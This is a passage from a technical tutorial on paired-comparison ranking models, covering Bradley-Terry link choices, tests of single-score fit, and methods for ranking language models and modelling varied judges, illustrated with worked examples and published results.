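| First against second | 2 | 85.2% | 1.55 | 82.5% |
| Second against third | 1 | 75.0% | 0.96 | 72.3% |
| First against third | 3 | 89.8% | 2.51 | 92.5% |

The fit gets the order right because, with equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their wins, and under any increasing link the items with higher scores win more often in the long run. But the fit makes the upper gap only 1.6 times as large as the lower one, when the true ratio is 2. It also understates the weakest item's chance of beating the strongest, at 7.5% instead of 10.2%.

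Even the order of two items can depend on the link when different numbers of comparisons connect them to a third item. Suppose P beats Q 90% of the time, R beats S 75% of the time, S beats Q 75% of the time, and nobody has compared any other pair. All three links below reproduce those win rates exactly but differ in how they rank P and R.

| Link | Chance that P beats R |
|---|---|
| Normal | 47% |
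| Logistic | 50% |
| Cauchy | 76% |

More comparisons of the same three pairs would not settle the matter.

### A free link also frees the unit

A fixed link function sets the unit of the scores by fixing the spread of the noise. If the link is unknown, we need another way to set the unit.

A free link can also leave the relative sizes of the gaps undetermined. In the running example, an increasing link can fit all three win rates exactly whenever A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C. Leads of 2 and 1 fit perfectly, as do leads of 10 and 1. More items would narrow the possibilities, but a handful of items will not determine the gaps.

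A covariate that shifts the lead by known amounts can solve both problems. Suppose judges choose between two coffees while the experimenter varies the price difference at random. If judges are equally likely to choose either coffee when the better one costs £2 more, its lead is worth £2 under any symmetric link function.

### The special regressor

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, build a model on this idea. Item i beats item j when

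u_i − u_j + v + bz > e

Here e is noise with an unspecified distribution, and v is the *special regressor*, the counterpart of the price difference. Other covariates, such as home advantage, go into z and have unknown coefficients b. Both v and z change sign when the two items swap places. Fixing the coefficient of v at 1 puts the scores in the units of v, and a reference item with a score of 0 fixes the zero point. (If v lowers i's chances, its coefficient is −1 instead.)

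The data can determine the scores and b under four main conditions:

- v varies continuously, even among comparisons with the same z, and it affects the results.
- The range of v is wide enough to overturn any combination of lead, other covariates and noise.
- The noise is independent of the covariates and averages zero.
- The free scores cannot already explain the differences in z, as they could if z were a fixed feature of each item.

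The second condition is demanding. Normal and logistic noise have no upper limit, so strictly speaking v would need an unlimited range too.

Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a covariate v that takes values from −5 to −2 and from 2 to 5. If i leads j by 1, i wins every time v is positive and loses every time v is negative. The same happens with any lead between 0 and 1, so no amount of data can distinguish these leads. Letting v take every value from −5 to 5 solves the problem. At v = −1, for instance, i wins half the time if its lead is 1, but only a quarter of the time if its lead is 0.5.

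### Turn wins into a linear regression

The method replaces each result with a number whose average equals the lead:

Y = (result − [v > 0]) / f(v | z)

The result is 1 if i wins and 0 if i loses. The bracket is 1 when v is positive and 0 otherwise, and f is the probability density of v given z.

1. Write L for u_i − u_j + bz. For a given noise e, item i wins exactly when v > e − L.
2. Averaging over v multiplies each value by its density, which cancels the f in the denominator. What remains is the signed area between a step at e − L and a step at 0.
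3. That area is L − e, provided that both steps lie within the range of v.
4. The noise averages zero, so the average of Y is L.

Suppose v in the toy example is spread evenly from −5 to 5, so its density is 0.1. Then Y is 10 when i wins despite a negative v, −10 when i loses despite a positive v, and 0 otherwise. With a lead of 1, the first case occurs in 10% of comparisons and the second never occurs, so Y averages 1, which equals the lead. The method loses precision by not assuming a link, since Y is 0 in the other 90% of comparisons and a single Y has a standard deviation of 3.

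The density f is usually unknown, so Song and colleagues estimate it with a *smoothing kernel*, which gives more weight to observations whose covariate values are near the point of interest. Unlike the covariance kernel of the earlier sections, it puts no prior on the scores. Its bandwidth controls how far the smoothing reaches. To choose the bandwidth, they replace the result with [v + δ > 0] for known shifts δ from 0.1 to 0.9, and pick the bandwidth whose transformed averages come closest to those shifts.

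Two least-squares steps then give the estimates:

1. Remove from Y and z everything that differences between free scores could explain. Regress what is left of Y on what is left of z to get b.
2. Subtract bz from Y and fit the scores to the remainder by least squares. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, an item's score is its total over all opponents minus the reference item's total, divided by the number of items. (Repeated comparisons of a pair are averaged first.)

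Neither step needs an iterative search. The density estimates are the slow part. Their running time grows as the fourth power of the number of items, so ten times as many items take 10,000 times as long.

Song and colleagues prove that all the estimates converge to the true values as the number of items n grows, even with one comparison per pair. The errors are approximately normal and shrink at a rate of 1/√n for a score and 1/n for a coefficient in b, because each score is estimated mainly from about n comparisons and each coefficient from about n²/2. The proof assumes that judges compare every pair, but further simulations suggest that the method also works when some pairs are never compared.

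### What the simulations show

With 101 items, one comparison per pair and normal noise, the reported scores had biases below 0.01, and their 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 97% of 1,000 runs. The scores were still imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 0.28, while the true scores ranged only from 0 to 0.92. Three comparisons per pair reduced the standard deviation to about 0.16.

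Song and colleagues also compared their method with a Bradley-Terry model that includes the same covariates. The table gives the bias for the highest-scoring item they report.

| True noise | Unspecified link | Logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | −0.008 | 0.167 |
| Logistic, standard deviation 1 | −0.016 | 0.206 |
| Mixture of two normals, standard deviation 1 | 0.006 | 0.216 |
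| Logistic, standard deviation 1.81 | −0.070 | 0.012 |

These results exaggerate the harm from a wrong shape. In the second row, the Bradley-Terry model assumes the right shape but the wrong spread, because the comparison fixed both the coefficient of v and the spread of the noise. An analyst would normally estimate the coefficient of v by logistic regression and divide the scores by it, which would remove this bias in large samples. The bias under the mixture is hardly larger, even though the mixture is skewed and has two peaks, so the wrong spread probably causes most of that bias too.

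The logistic model estimated b without noticeable bias in every case. The design of the simulation is enough to explain this, though Song and colleagues suggest that the large number of comparisons may be the reason. The direct effect of z on the results exactly cancels its indirect effect through v, so the logistic fit would give the right b whatever the noise. With other coefficients, a wrong link could bias b too.

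### A season of basketball

The real-data example covers 1,230 games among the 30 teams of the National Basketball Association in the 2018–19 season. The special regressor is the difference between the two teams' winning percentages in the previous month, with a pre-season forecast used for the first month. Playing at home adds 0.065 to a team's lead (95% interval 0.008 to 0.122), equivalent to a recent winning percentage about 6.5 points higher. Playing away on two successive days lowers the lead by an estimated 0.098, but this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.23).

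Milwaukee ranks first and Toronto second, both with scores of 1.98, followed by Golden State at 1.87. New York, the reference team, is last at 0. The scores measure what remains after accounting for recent form, so they don't simply follow the season's wins. Orlando won 42 games, one more than Detroit, but ranks 21st to Detroit's 14th.

The gaps between these scores are doubtful. Winning percentages can differ by at most 1 in the model's units, but Milwaukee's estimated lead over New York is almost 2, so no possible value of v could offset it. The wide-range condition therefore fails if the estimates are even roughly right. In the data, teams with much higher recent winning percentages than their opponents appear to win only 13% of the time, so Song and colleagues set the coefficient of v to −1. The most likely explanation for the low figure is a subtraction in the wrong order, which the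 negative coefficient would correct.

### Learn an increasing link from the results

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, estimates the link without a special regressor. The model requires that an item's chance of winning never fall as its score lead grows, and that the chances at leads of d and −d sum to 1. The link can otherwise have any shape, including flat stretches. (This kind of monotonicity concerns the link, and doesn't guarantee that an extra win raises the winner's score.)

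The fit alternates between the scores and the link:

1. Fit the scores with a logistic link.
2. Sort the compared pairs by score lead. Wherever a larger lead goes with a lower win rate, pool the neighbouring pairs and give them their average win rate. Repeat until the rates are in order, then join them with straight lines.
3. Refit the scores with the new link, and return to step 2.

In the running example, the fitted leads are 0.44 for B over C, 0.89 for A over B and 1.33 for A over C, with win rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. The win rates already increase with the lead, so the new link passes through all three points and stays at 80% for any larger lead. This perfect fit is not evidence that the link is right. If A had beaten C only six times out of ten, step 2 would have pooled that result with A's 70% against B and assigned 65% to both pairs.

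Each round can only improve the fit to the training data, so too many rounds overfit. Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by cross-validation. Step 3 may stop at a local optimum because the problem is no longer convex. If the link is flat around zero, items with different scores can tie, so the method ranks items by their total predicted chance of beating the others, instead of by score. The link can also assign a probability of exactly 0 to a result that later occurs, which makes the log loss infinite, so the main tests use squared error.

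In simulations with a Cauchy link, the isotonic model predicted better than Bradley-Terry when data were very scarce or when there were many players or many matches per pair. The gain with scarce data also appeared when the true link was logistic, so it came from reducing overfitting. Only the gain with plentiful data depended on Bradley-Terry's logistic link being wrong. Updating the link once, without refitting the scores, usually worked best.

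The next table gives the squared error on held-out pairs for three sports, after training on 30% or 90% of the pairs that had met.

| Data | Bradley-Terry, 30% | Isotonic, 30% | Bradley-Terry, 90% | Isotonic, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League football, 2024–25 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Major League Baseball, 2025 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Men's professional tennis, 2025 | 0.402 | 0.340 | 0.254 | 0.253 |

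The large improvement is in tennis, but predicting 50% for every tennis match would give an error of at most 0.25, lower than that of either model. Most pairs of players met only once, and the Bradley-Terry model in this test had no prior on its scores. Adding one might have helped as much as the new link did. Rankings improved slightly in all three sports. With 90% of the pairs, the rank correlation with held-out results rose from 0.410 to 0.424 for football, from 0.144 to 0.153 for baseball and from 0.189 to 0.193 for tennis.

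### Rank language models without assuming Bradley-Terry

When users vote between answers from two language models, the better model may depend on the prompt. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, therefore start from the probability that users prefer one model to another on a given prompt, with no formula linking it to scores. They then define a model's score as a chosen function of these probabilities, averaged over prompts. They consider three such functions:

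- **The Borda score** is the model's average chance of beating the others.
- **The Rank Centrality score** comes from a random walk between models, as in the earlier method of that name.
- **The Bradley-Terry projection** finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds of all the pairs. It equals the average Bradley-Terry score when that model is true, and still has a clear meaning when it isn't.

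If we use the observed win rates as the probabilities, the Borda scores of A, B and C equal their win shares. The projection gives scores of 0.74, −0.15 and −0.60, almost the same as the maximum likelihood scores.

The estimation starts with a machine-learning classifier that predicts votes from the prompt and the pair of models. Using its predictions directly would carry its errors into the scores, so the method adds a correction:

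score = average over prompts of [F(predictions) + sum over judged pairs of (effect on F) × (vote − prediction) / (chance of selecting the pair)]

F is the chosen function. If the classifier gives A a 60% chance against B but users choose A 70% of the time, the correction adds ten percentage points on average. Dividing by the chance that a pair is selected makes up for pairs that users rarely judge. The classifier never trains on the votes used to correct it.

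This approach requires the prompt for each vote, and every pair must have a nonzero chance of being selected for every kind of prompt. Given the prompt, the selection of pairs must not depend on the votes. The classifier must be reasonably accurate. An automated judge's output can be an extra input, and the correction still protects the scores if that judge is biased.

In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, the corrected 95% intervals for the Bradley-Terry projection contained the true scores in 85% to 90% of runs, compared with 5% to 9% for uncorrected intervals from the same classifier. Coverage for the Borda scores was 94% to 97%. These tests didn't compare the corrected intervals with ordinary Bradley-Terry ones, so they don't show an advantage over those. In a separate simulation, a corrected estimator that assumed Bradley-Terry had the smallest error when that model was true, but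 the estimator without that assumption did better when the votes departed from Bradley-Terry.

Frauen and colleagues also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena on 32,980 prompts and 20 models. All three kinds of score gave rankings broadly similar to an earlier published one, with the Bradley-Terry projection differing the most. The uncorrected intervals had almost no width, which is implausible for this amount of data. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the example can't show which score is most accurate.

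### Share information between tasks

Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, keep the logistic link but drop the assumption that each language model has a single score. They give each model one score per task, such as coding or mathematics, and assume that the table of scores has *low rank*, meaning a few underlying abilities account for all the scores. With 30 models and 10 tasks, fitting Bradley-Terry separately to each task involves 290 free scores. A table of rank 3 has 108 free parameters, so votes on one task help to estimate scores on another.

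Li and colleagues estimate individual quantities, such as one model's score in mathematics or its chance of beating a particular rival in that subject. After fitting the table, they use held-out votes to correct each estimate for errors in the fit. Their main test on real data uses 81,150 Arena votes. They treated separate Bradley-Terry fits to all these votes as the truth, then repeatedly estimated two target quantities from 20% of the votes.

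| Target | Method | Typical standard error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score | Separate Bradley-Terry fits | 0.274 | 99.8% |
| | Low-rank | 0.163 | 93.0% |
| Chance that it beats Claude Opus 4 in mathematics | Separate Bradley-Terry fits | 0.061 | 95.4% |
| | Low-rank | 0.052 | 95.4% |

The low-rank intervals are about 40% narrower for the score and 15% narrower for the chance of winning. But the benchmark comes from the same votes and uses the same logistic link, so this test can't show whether that link is wrong. A second low-rank method, which gives up some precision for stability, has wider intervals than the separate fits.

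The method needs a task label for every vote and enough votes linking the models across tasks. The low-rank assumption must also be roughly true. In the Arena data, three components explained about 95% of the variation in the separately fitted scores. The benefit should be largest when each task has few votes. In a simulation with 200 models, 200 tasks and about 300 votes per task, the average error was 0.28 with the low-rank fit and 2.69 with separate fits.

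### When a fixed link is good enough

A fixed link is usually adequate for ranking items when judges have compared every pair about equally often. It is also adequate for predicting results between items of similar strength if most of the data come from such pairs. With only a few items, there are few alternatives to a fixed link, because the items' win rates can't determine the link.

Predictions for distant pairs need more care because they vary more with the choice of link. Suppose X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time. Z's chance of beating X is then 0.5% with the normal link, 1.2% with the logistic link and 5.1% with the Cauchy link. A hundred direct comparisons of X and Z would produce about one upset under the logistic link and five under the Cauchy link, so even a modest number of comparisons between distant items is a useful check on the link.

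With many items, an analyst can group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with its actual win rate. If favourites with a predicted 95% chance win only 88% of the time, a stronger prior is the first remedy to try, since overfitting also makes predictions too extreme. If the mismatch remains and there are plenty of data, a single isotonic update is a simple next step. The special regressor is worth considering when the experimenter can randomly vary something like price over a wide range.

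## Test whether one score per item is enough

Suppose judges compare each pair among X, Y and Z ten times. X beats Y 9 to 1, Y beats Z 9 to 1, and Z beats X 9 to 1. Each item has ten wins and ten losses, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and every pair a 50% chance, although the judges were nearly unanimous about each pair. The output shows no sign of this failure. The results satisfy Ford's condition, the estimates are finite, and each score difference has an ordinary standard error of 0.52. More comparisons would shrink the standard errors without improving the predictions.

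Another link function would not help, because with any increasing link, X would still need a higher score than Y, Y a higher score than Z, and Z a higher score than X, which is impossible.

### What a single score implies

Every model that passes a score difference through an increasing, symmetric link has a property called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Write P_ij for the chance that i beats j. If P_ij and P_jk are both at least ½, then

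P_ik ≥ max(P_ij, P_jk)

The win rates in the running example pass the test because A beats C 80% of the time, more often than A beats B (70%) or B beats C (60%).

Weak stochastic transitivity only requires P_ik to be at least ½. Data can satisfy the weak version even when one score per item fits them badly. Suppose A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% of the time, and A beat C only 60% of the time. The order would be clear, but with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit would predict 68%, 68% and 82%. It would predict the most lopsided results for A and C, the most evenly matched pair in the data.

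Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, assume nothing about the link beyond strong stochastic transitivity. The best estimator is then hard to compute. A simple method converges to the right probabilities, but more slowly than the best possible rate.

A circle in the data can arise by chance even when the true preferences don't run in a circle. If three items are equally good and judges compare each pair an odd number of times, the majorities form a circle a quarter of the time.

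### Look at the pairs one at a time

The most direct check is the *residual* of each pair, the gap between observed and expected wins divided by its standard deviation:

(c_ij − n_ij P_ij) / √(n_ij P_ij (1 − P_ij))

For X against Y, the residual is (9 − 5)/√2.5, or about 2.5. For A against B in the running example, it is −0.06. With 100 items and all 4,950 pairs, about 225 residuals would exceed 2 in size by chance, so a few large ones mean little. Large residuals deserve attention if they recur in a second batch of comparisons, or if they form a cycle of three items in which each beats the next more often than the model predicts. Repeated verdicts from one judge can also inflate residuals, because those verdicts are not independent.

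A calibration plot, which groups comparisons by predicted probability, can fail to show the problem. In the circle, every prediction is 50%. If the analyst lists the two items of each comparison in random order, errors in opposite directions cancel within the group, so the first item wins about half the time and the plot looks perfect.

Held-out likelihood does detect the circle if the rival model can represent one. The simplest rival estimates a separate win rate for each pair, adding one invented win and one invented loss to keep the estimates away from 0 and 1. After the thirty comparisons above, it gives each 9-to-1 favourite a 10-in-12 chance of winning. If the true rate is 90%, its average log loss on new comparisons is 0.34, against 0.69 for the single-score model. The analyst should hold out some comparisons from each pair, rather than whole pairs or items, because a model with separate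 win rates cannot predict a pair with no data.

### Formal tests

When every pair has many comparisons, a likelihood-ratio test can compare the same two models without the invented results. If Bradley-Terry is true, twice the difference in their log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With n items and all pairs compared, this distribution has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, the number of win rates minus the number of free scores. The test statistic for the circle is 22.1 on one degree of freedom, and a value at least that large would occur about three times in a million if Bradley-Terry were true. The statistic for the running example is 0.01.

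With three items, the test is to multiply the odds around the triangle. Under Bradley-Terry the product is 1. It is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 for the circle and 7/3 × 6/4 × 2/8 = 0.88 for the running example. The second result fits Bradley-Terry but is only weak evidence for it, because with ten comparisons per pair the product would be significant only above about 11 or below 1/11.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, state the condition in terms of the random walk behind Rank Centrality. The choice probabilities follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly when, for every compared pair i and j, the walker moves from i to j as often as from j to i in the long run. They also require the two probabilities in a pair to sum to 1, which fails if the item listed first has an advantage. In the circle, the walker spends a third of its time at each item but steps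 in one direction nine times as often as in the other.

Makur and Singh's test adds up estimates of the squared imbalances. With n items and k comparisons for every pair, the smallest typical deviation that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the number of items halves it, even with the same number of comparisons per pair. The theory doesn't determine the constant, so they set the test's threshold by permuting the data. No test can show whether pairs that nobody compared would fit the model.

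They also prove that a deviation of order 1/√n is enough to make the random-walk scores rank items differently from their average win rates. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, maximum likelihood always ranks items in the same order as their win counts.

### A rejected model can still predict best

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested Bradley-Terry on eight large data sets and rejected it on all of them (p ≤ 0.001). For seven, they fitted scores to one part of the games, then checked whether those scores improved a new Bradley-Terry fit to the rest. If the model were true, the old scores could not improve the new fit.

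However, these rejections are not evidence of circles. The new fit's free scores already absorb any multiple of the difference between two old scores, so only the sum of the two old scores can add information. The sum helps if the player listed first has an advantage, as White does in chess. If the listing order were random, the sum would not help, no matter how many circles the data contained.

The same paper then compared how well several rating systems predicted the next game. The table gives the average log loss for Elo, for a version of Elo that can represent cycles because it gives each competitor several numbers, and for a separate win rate for each pair.

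| Data | Games per competitor | Elo | Several numbers each | Win rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo or a close variant with one score per competitor predicted best on seven of the eight data sets. A richer model predicted best only on Hearthstone, which has 27 competitors and thousands of games for each. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that richer models predict better than Elo once data that violate Bradley-Terry become dense enough. A test on a large data set can therefore decisively reject the single-score model even when the data are too sparse for a richer model to predict better.

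### When comparison data fit Bradley-Terry

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the data instead of assuming that scores exist. Let P(i, j) be the probability that a comparison drawn at random from the data has i as the winner and j as the loser. The chance that i beats j, given that the two meet, is

P(i, j) / (P(i, j) + P(j, i))

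These chances fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly when every item has a positive number h such that

P(i, j) / P(j, i) = h(i) / h(j)

for all compared pairs. The left side is the odds that i beats j, so h is the strength and its logarithm is the score. In applications with a context, such as a question and two answers, the same condition applies within each context.

One way to produce such data is to draw winners and losers independently, winners from a distribution p₊ and losers from another distribution p₋. Then P(i, j) = p₊(i) p₋(j), and the condition holds with

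score of i = log(p₊(i) / p₋(i))

For example, suppose a good source produces three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a poor source produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the good source's answer always counts as the winner. Each answer's strength is its probability under the good source divided by its probability under the poor one, so the strengths are 3, 1 and 0.2. The first answer beats the third with odds of 15 to 1, which is the ratio of 0.6 × 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.2. The score measures how much more often the good source produces an answer than the poor one does, regardless of whether people like the answer.

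The reverse is only partly true. Any Bradley-Terry model has the same choice probabilities as some pair of independent distributions, but the data need not come from that pair. In a round robin, for example, the winner and loser are never independent because no item meets itself, yet the results can follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone writes the winning answer by editing the losing one. Such dependence is a reason to check the model's fit, but isn't by itself evidence against the model.

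### The schedule helps to decide the scores

If no Bradley-Terry model is right, fitting finds the closest one in a particular sense. The proof takes three steps.

1. With unlimited data, the average loss is the sum of −P(i, j) log σ(u_i − u_j) over all ordered pairs, where σ is the logistic function. Put the terms for (i, j) and (j, i) together.
2. Each unordered pair then contributes its frequency in the data, P(i, j) + P(j, i), times the cross-entropy between the true and fitted chances of winning.
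3. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the true chance plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true chance to the fitted one. The entropy does not depend on the scores.

Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes the average divergence, weighted by how often each pair was compared. If a Bradley-Terry model is true, the divergence can reach zero for every pair, so the weights affect only the precision of the estimates. Otherwise, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, and the best-fitting scores depend on the weights.

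The circle gives an extreme example of this if the win rates stay at 90% but two of the pairs are compared 100 times each and the third only 10 times.

| Pair with few comparisons | Fitted scores of X, Y and Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Z and X | 1.48, 0, −1.48 | X, Y, Z |
| X and Y | −1.48, 1.48, 0 | Y, Z, X |
| Y and Z | 0, −1.48, 1.48 | Z, X, Y |

Any of the three items can come first, even though the judges' opinions stay the same. In the first row, the model gives X a 95% chance of beating Z, but the true chance is 10%. Tang and colleagues warn that uneven matchmaking can keep Elo from producing a consistent order even when the true preferences contain no cycles. Refitting the model with equal weight on each pair is an easy check. If the ranking changes by more than sampling error can explain, one score per item is not enough.

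Pukdee and colleagues tested the result with simulated preferences. They altered the preferences from a Bradley-Terry model so that no set of scores could reproduce them exactly, but the closest scores stayed the same. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07 under the altered preferences, about as far as under the original ones. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 under the original preferences, because even the closest scores give the wrong probabilities for the altered preferences.

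### Margin and connectivity

In the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, how quickly a correct model learns to order items depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity. The *margin* is the true score gap between two items. The estimated order is right if the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, so wide gaps tolerate more error. *Connectivity*, λ, measures how well the compared pairs constrain the scores on the pairs of interest. For any two candidate score functions, there is a ratio between their average squared disagreement about the gaps in the compared pairs and the variance of their difference across the test items. λ is the smallest such ratio. When each item has its own free score, λ corresponds to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, which is zero if the graph is disconnected.

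Their bound says that, for any gap size k,

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a gap of at least k − constant / (k² λ)

where the constant falls as the sample grows. Halving λ doubles the second term, and halving k quadruples it.

In the experiments a small neural network learned scores for sixteen items, each with 128 features. Spreading the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy most when comparisons were few and for the pairs with the smallest gaps. (Accuracy here means getting the order right, not the size of the gap.)

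Another experiment varied which losers appeared in the data. Choosing almost only weak losers, or almost only strong ones, produced low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and raising it improved accuracy only when the gaps were already wide.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections of language-model preferences, then tested them all on UltraFeedback.

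| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP does better than the two safety-focused collections despite its smaller gaps, which fits the theory. The ranking does not fit exactly, since PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test, so we cannot tell from four collections how much of its lead comes from the gaps.

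### Find out why one score fails

Pooled data can contain circles even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the items X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three judges then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Splitting the comparisons by judge, and asking some judges the same question twice, helps to identify what caused a circle.

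| Pattern | Likely cause | Model to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same circles appear within single judges and return on repetition | The criterion changes from pair to pair | Gaussian process on pairs |
| Each judge is consistent, but groups of judges disagree | Tastes differ | Personal scores, or a mixture |
| Some judges contradict themselves on repetition | Carelessness | Rater quality |

### Drop the score and model the pairs

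A buyer might choose between two laptops by price, but between either laptop and a tablet by weight. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, handle such shifts by giving each pair a lead h(a, b) that need not be a difference of two scores. The only requirement is that swapping the items reverses its sign. The covariance between the leads of two pairs is

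k(a, c) k(b, d) − k(a, d) k(b, c)

where k is an ordinary covariance kernel on items. This replaces the difference kernel, which forces leads to add up. With a sufficiently rich k, such as the Gaussian kernel, the new kernel can approximate any continuous preference function that reverses sign in this way and fades to zero far from the data.

If X, Y and Z have nothing in common, so that k is 0 between any two of them and 1 between each and itself, the three leads are independent. The fit to the 9-to-1 circle then gives each favourite a 78% chance. The prior pulls this below the observed 90%, but the model still picks the right favourite in all three pairs. The main drawback of this independence is that a win for X over Y and a win for Y over Z provide no evidence about X and Z, whereas a model with a single score per item would count both as evidence that X beats Z. The computation also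 needs a matrix with a row for each compared pair, and the output is a table of predictions instead of a ranking.

Chau and colleagues trained models on 70% of the contests in four real data sets and predicted the rest. One of the models was a logistic regression on the features of both items. Its training data contained every contest in both orders, so it in effect gives each item a single score that is linear in its features.

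| Data | Items | Gaussian process on pairs | Single-score Gaussian process | Single linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 35 | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Flat lizard contests | 77 | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football, by season | 32 | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations between papers | 1,025 | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Chau and colleagues take the improvement over the single-score Gaussian process as evidence that inconsistent preferences are everywhere. The last column weakens that conclusion. A single linear score gives most of the improvement for chameleons and the best result for football. Citations seldom form circles, because papers mostly cite earlier papers, so the gain on the citation data probably comes from using the features more flexibly. None of the models had item effects, which might also have helped. In simulations where one score function generated all the results,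 the single-score Gaussian process was better when comparisons were sparse.

The model can also be used to find groups of items that are comparable with one another but not with items in other groups. If there are L such groups, the matrix of leads has rank 2L, and clustering the items by its leading 2L singular vectors recovers the groups. Each group can then have its own ranking.

### Give each person a score function

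When tastes differ, the single score fails for the crowd but may work for each person. Fitting everyone separately needs many comparisons per person. The multi-user model of Houlsby and colleagues shares information by writing each person's leads as a weighted sum of a few common functions:

lead of i over j for person p = sum over d of w_pd h_d(i, j)

Each h_d has a Gaussian-process prior with the difference kernel, so it behaves like one shared taste, and w_pd is the weight that person p gives it. A second version predicts the weights from the person's own features. With 100 users and 15 or 20 training pairs each, the test errors on real data were:

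| Data | Separate fits | Shared functions | Shared functions and user features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 18.7% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
| Films | 21.7% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| UK election votes | 30.0% | 12.3% | 19.9% |
| Metals in Swiss soil | 18.1% | 15.3% | 15.9% |

User features made the predictions worse in all four cases, apparently because people with similar features did not have similar preferences. An earlier hierarchical model was about as accurate on three of the data sets and more accurate on the election data, with an error of 7.7%. However, it took longer to train.

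Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, add a consensus:

score of i for person p = t(i) + sum over c of v_c(i) w_c(p)

Here t is the crowd's shared score, and the sum is how the person's score differs from it. Unlike Houlsby and colleagues' model, this one scores individual items, so it can rank them for each person and for the crowd. The table shows its accuracy on choices between types of sushi.

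| People | Training pairs each | One score for everyone | Separate fits | Consensus and departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 100 | 20 | 65% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 65% | 75% | 76% |

At 20 pairs, almost all the benefit comes from letting scores differ between people. Sharing information between people matters at five pairs, when separate fits have little data.

Simpson and Gurevych also used 16,398 judgments by 1,442 crowd workers about which of two arguments was more convincing. On arguments left out of the training data, their model predicted the consensus with 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for one shared score function and 75% for a method that treats disagreement as error. Its predicted probabilities were no better than the shared function's, with a log loss of 0.52 compared with 0.51. Without the consensus, the model's accuracy on individual workers'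 choices fell from 72% to 68%, because many workers had made few judgments.

### Mixtures of groups

A Bradley-Terry mixture assumes a small number of groups, each with its own scores:

P(i beats j) = sum over groups h of ω_h σ(u_i^(h) − u_j^(h))

where ω_h is the share of judgments from group h. It can represent circles, but the pooled win rates may not determine its parts. Two groups and n items involve 2n − 1 unknowns. Three items supply only three win rates for five unknowns, and four items supply six for seven. Five items are the first to supply enough, and even then a matching count does not guarantee a unique answer. Fang and colleagues describe these mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse.

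Records of who made each judgment help a great deal. If X beats Y half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half the people may always choose X and the other half always Y. Pooled results are the same in both cases. If each person judges the pair twice, their two answers agree half the time in the first case and every time in the second, assuming people don't just repeat an answer they remember.

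### Allow for careless judges

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, keep one score per item and give each rater r a quality q_r between 0 and 1. The rater makes an informed choice with probability q_r and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(r picks i over j) = q_r σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − q_r)/2

The fit alternates between judging the choices and updating the estimates.

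1. For each choice, let P be the Bradley-Terry probability of the option that the rater picked. The probability that the choice was informed is qP / (qP + (1 − q)/2).
2. Set each rater's quality to the average of these probabilities over the rater's choices, adjusted by a prior.
3. Update the strengths with Zermelo's iteration and a gamma prior, counting each win by its probability of being informed.
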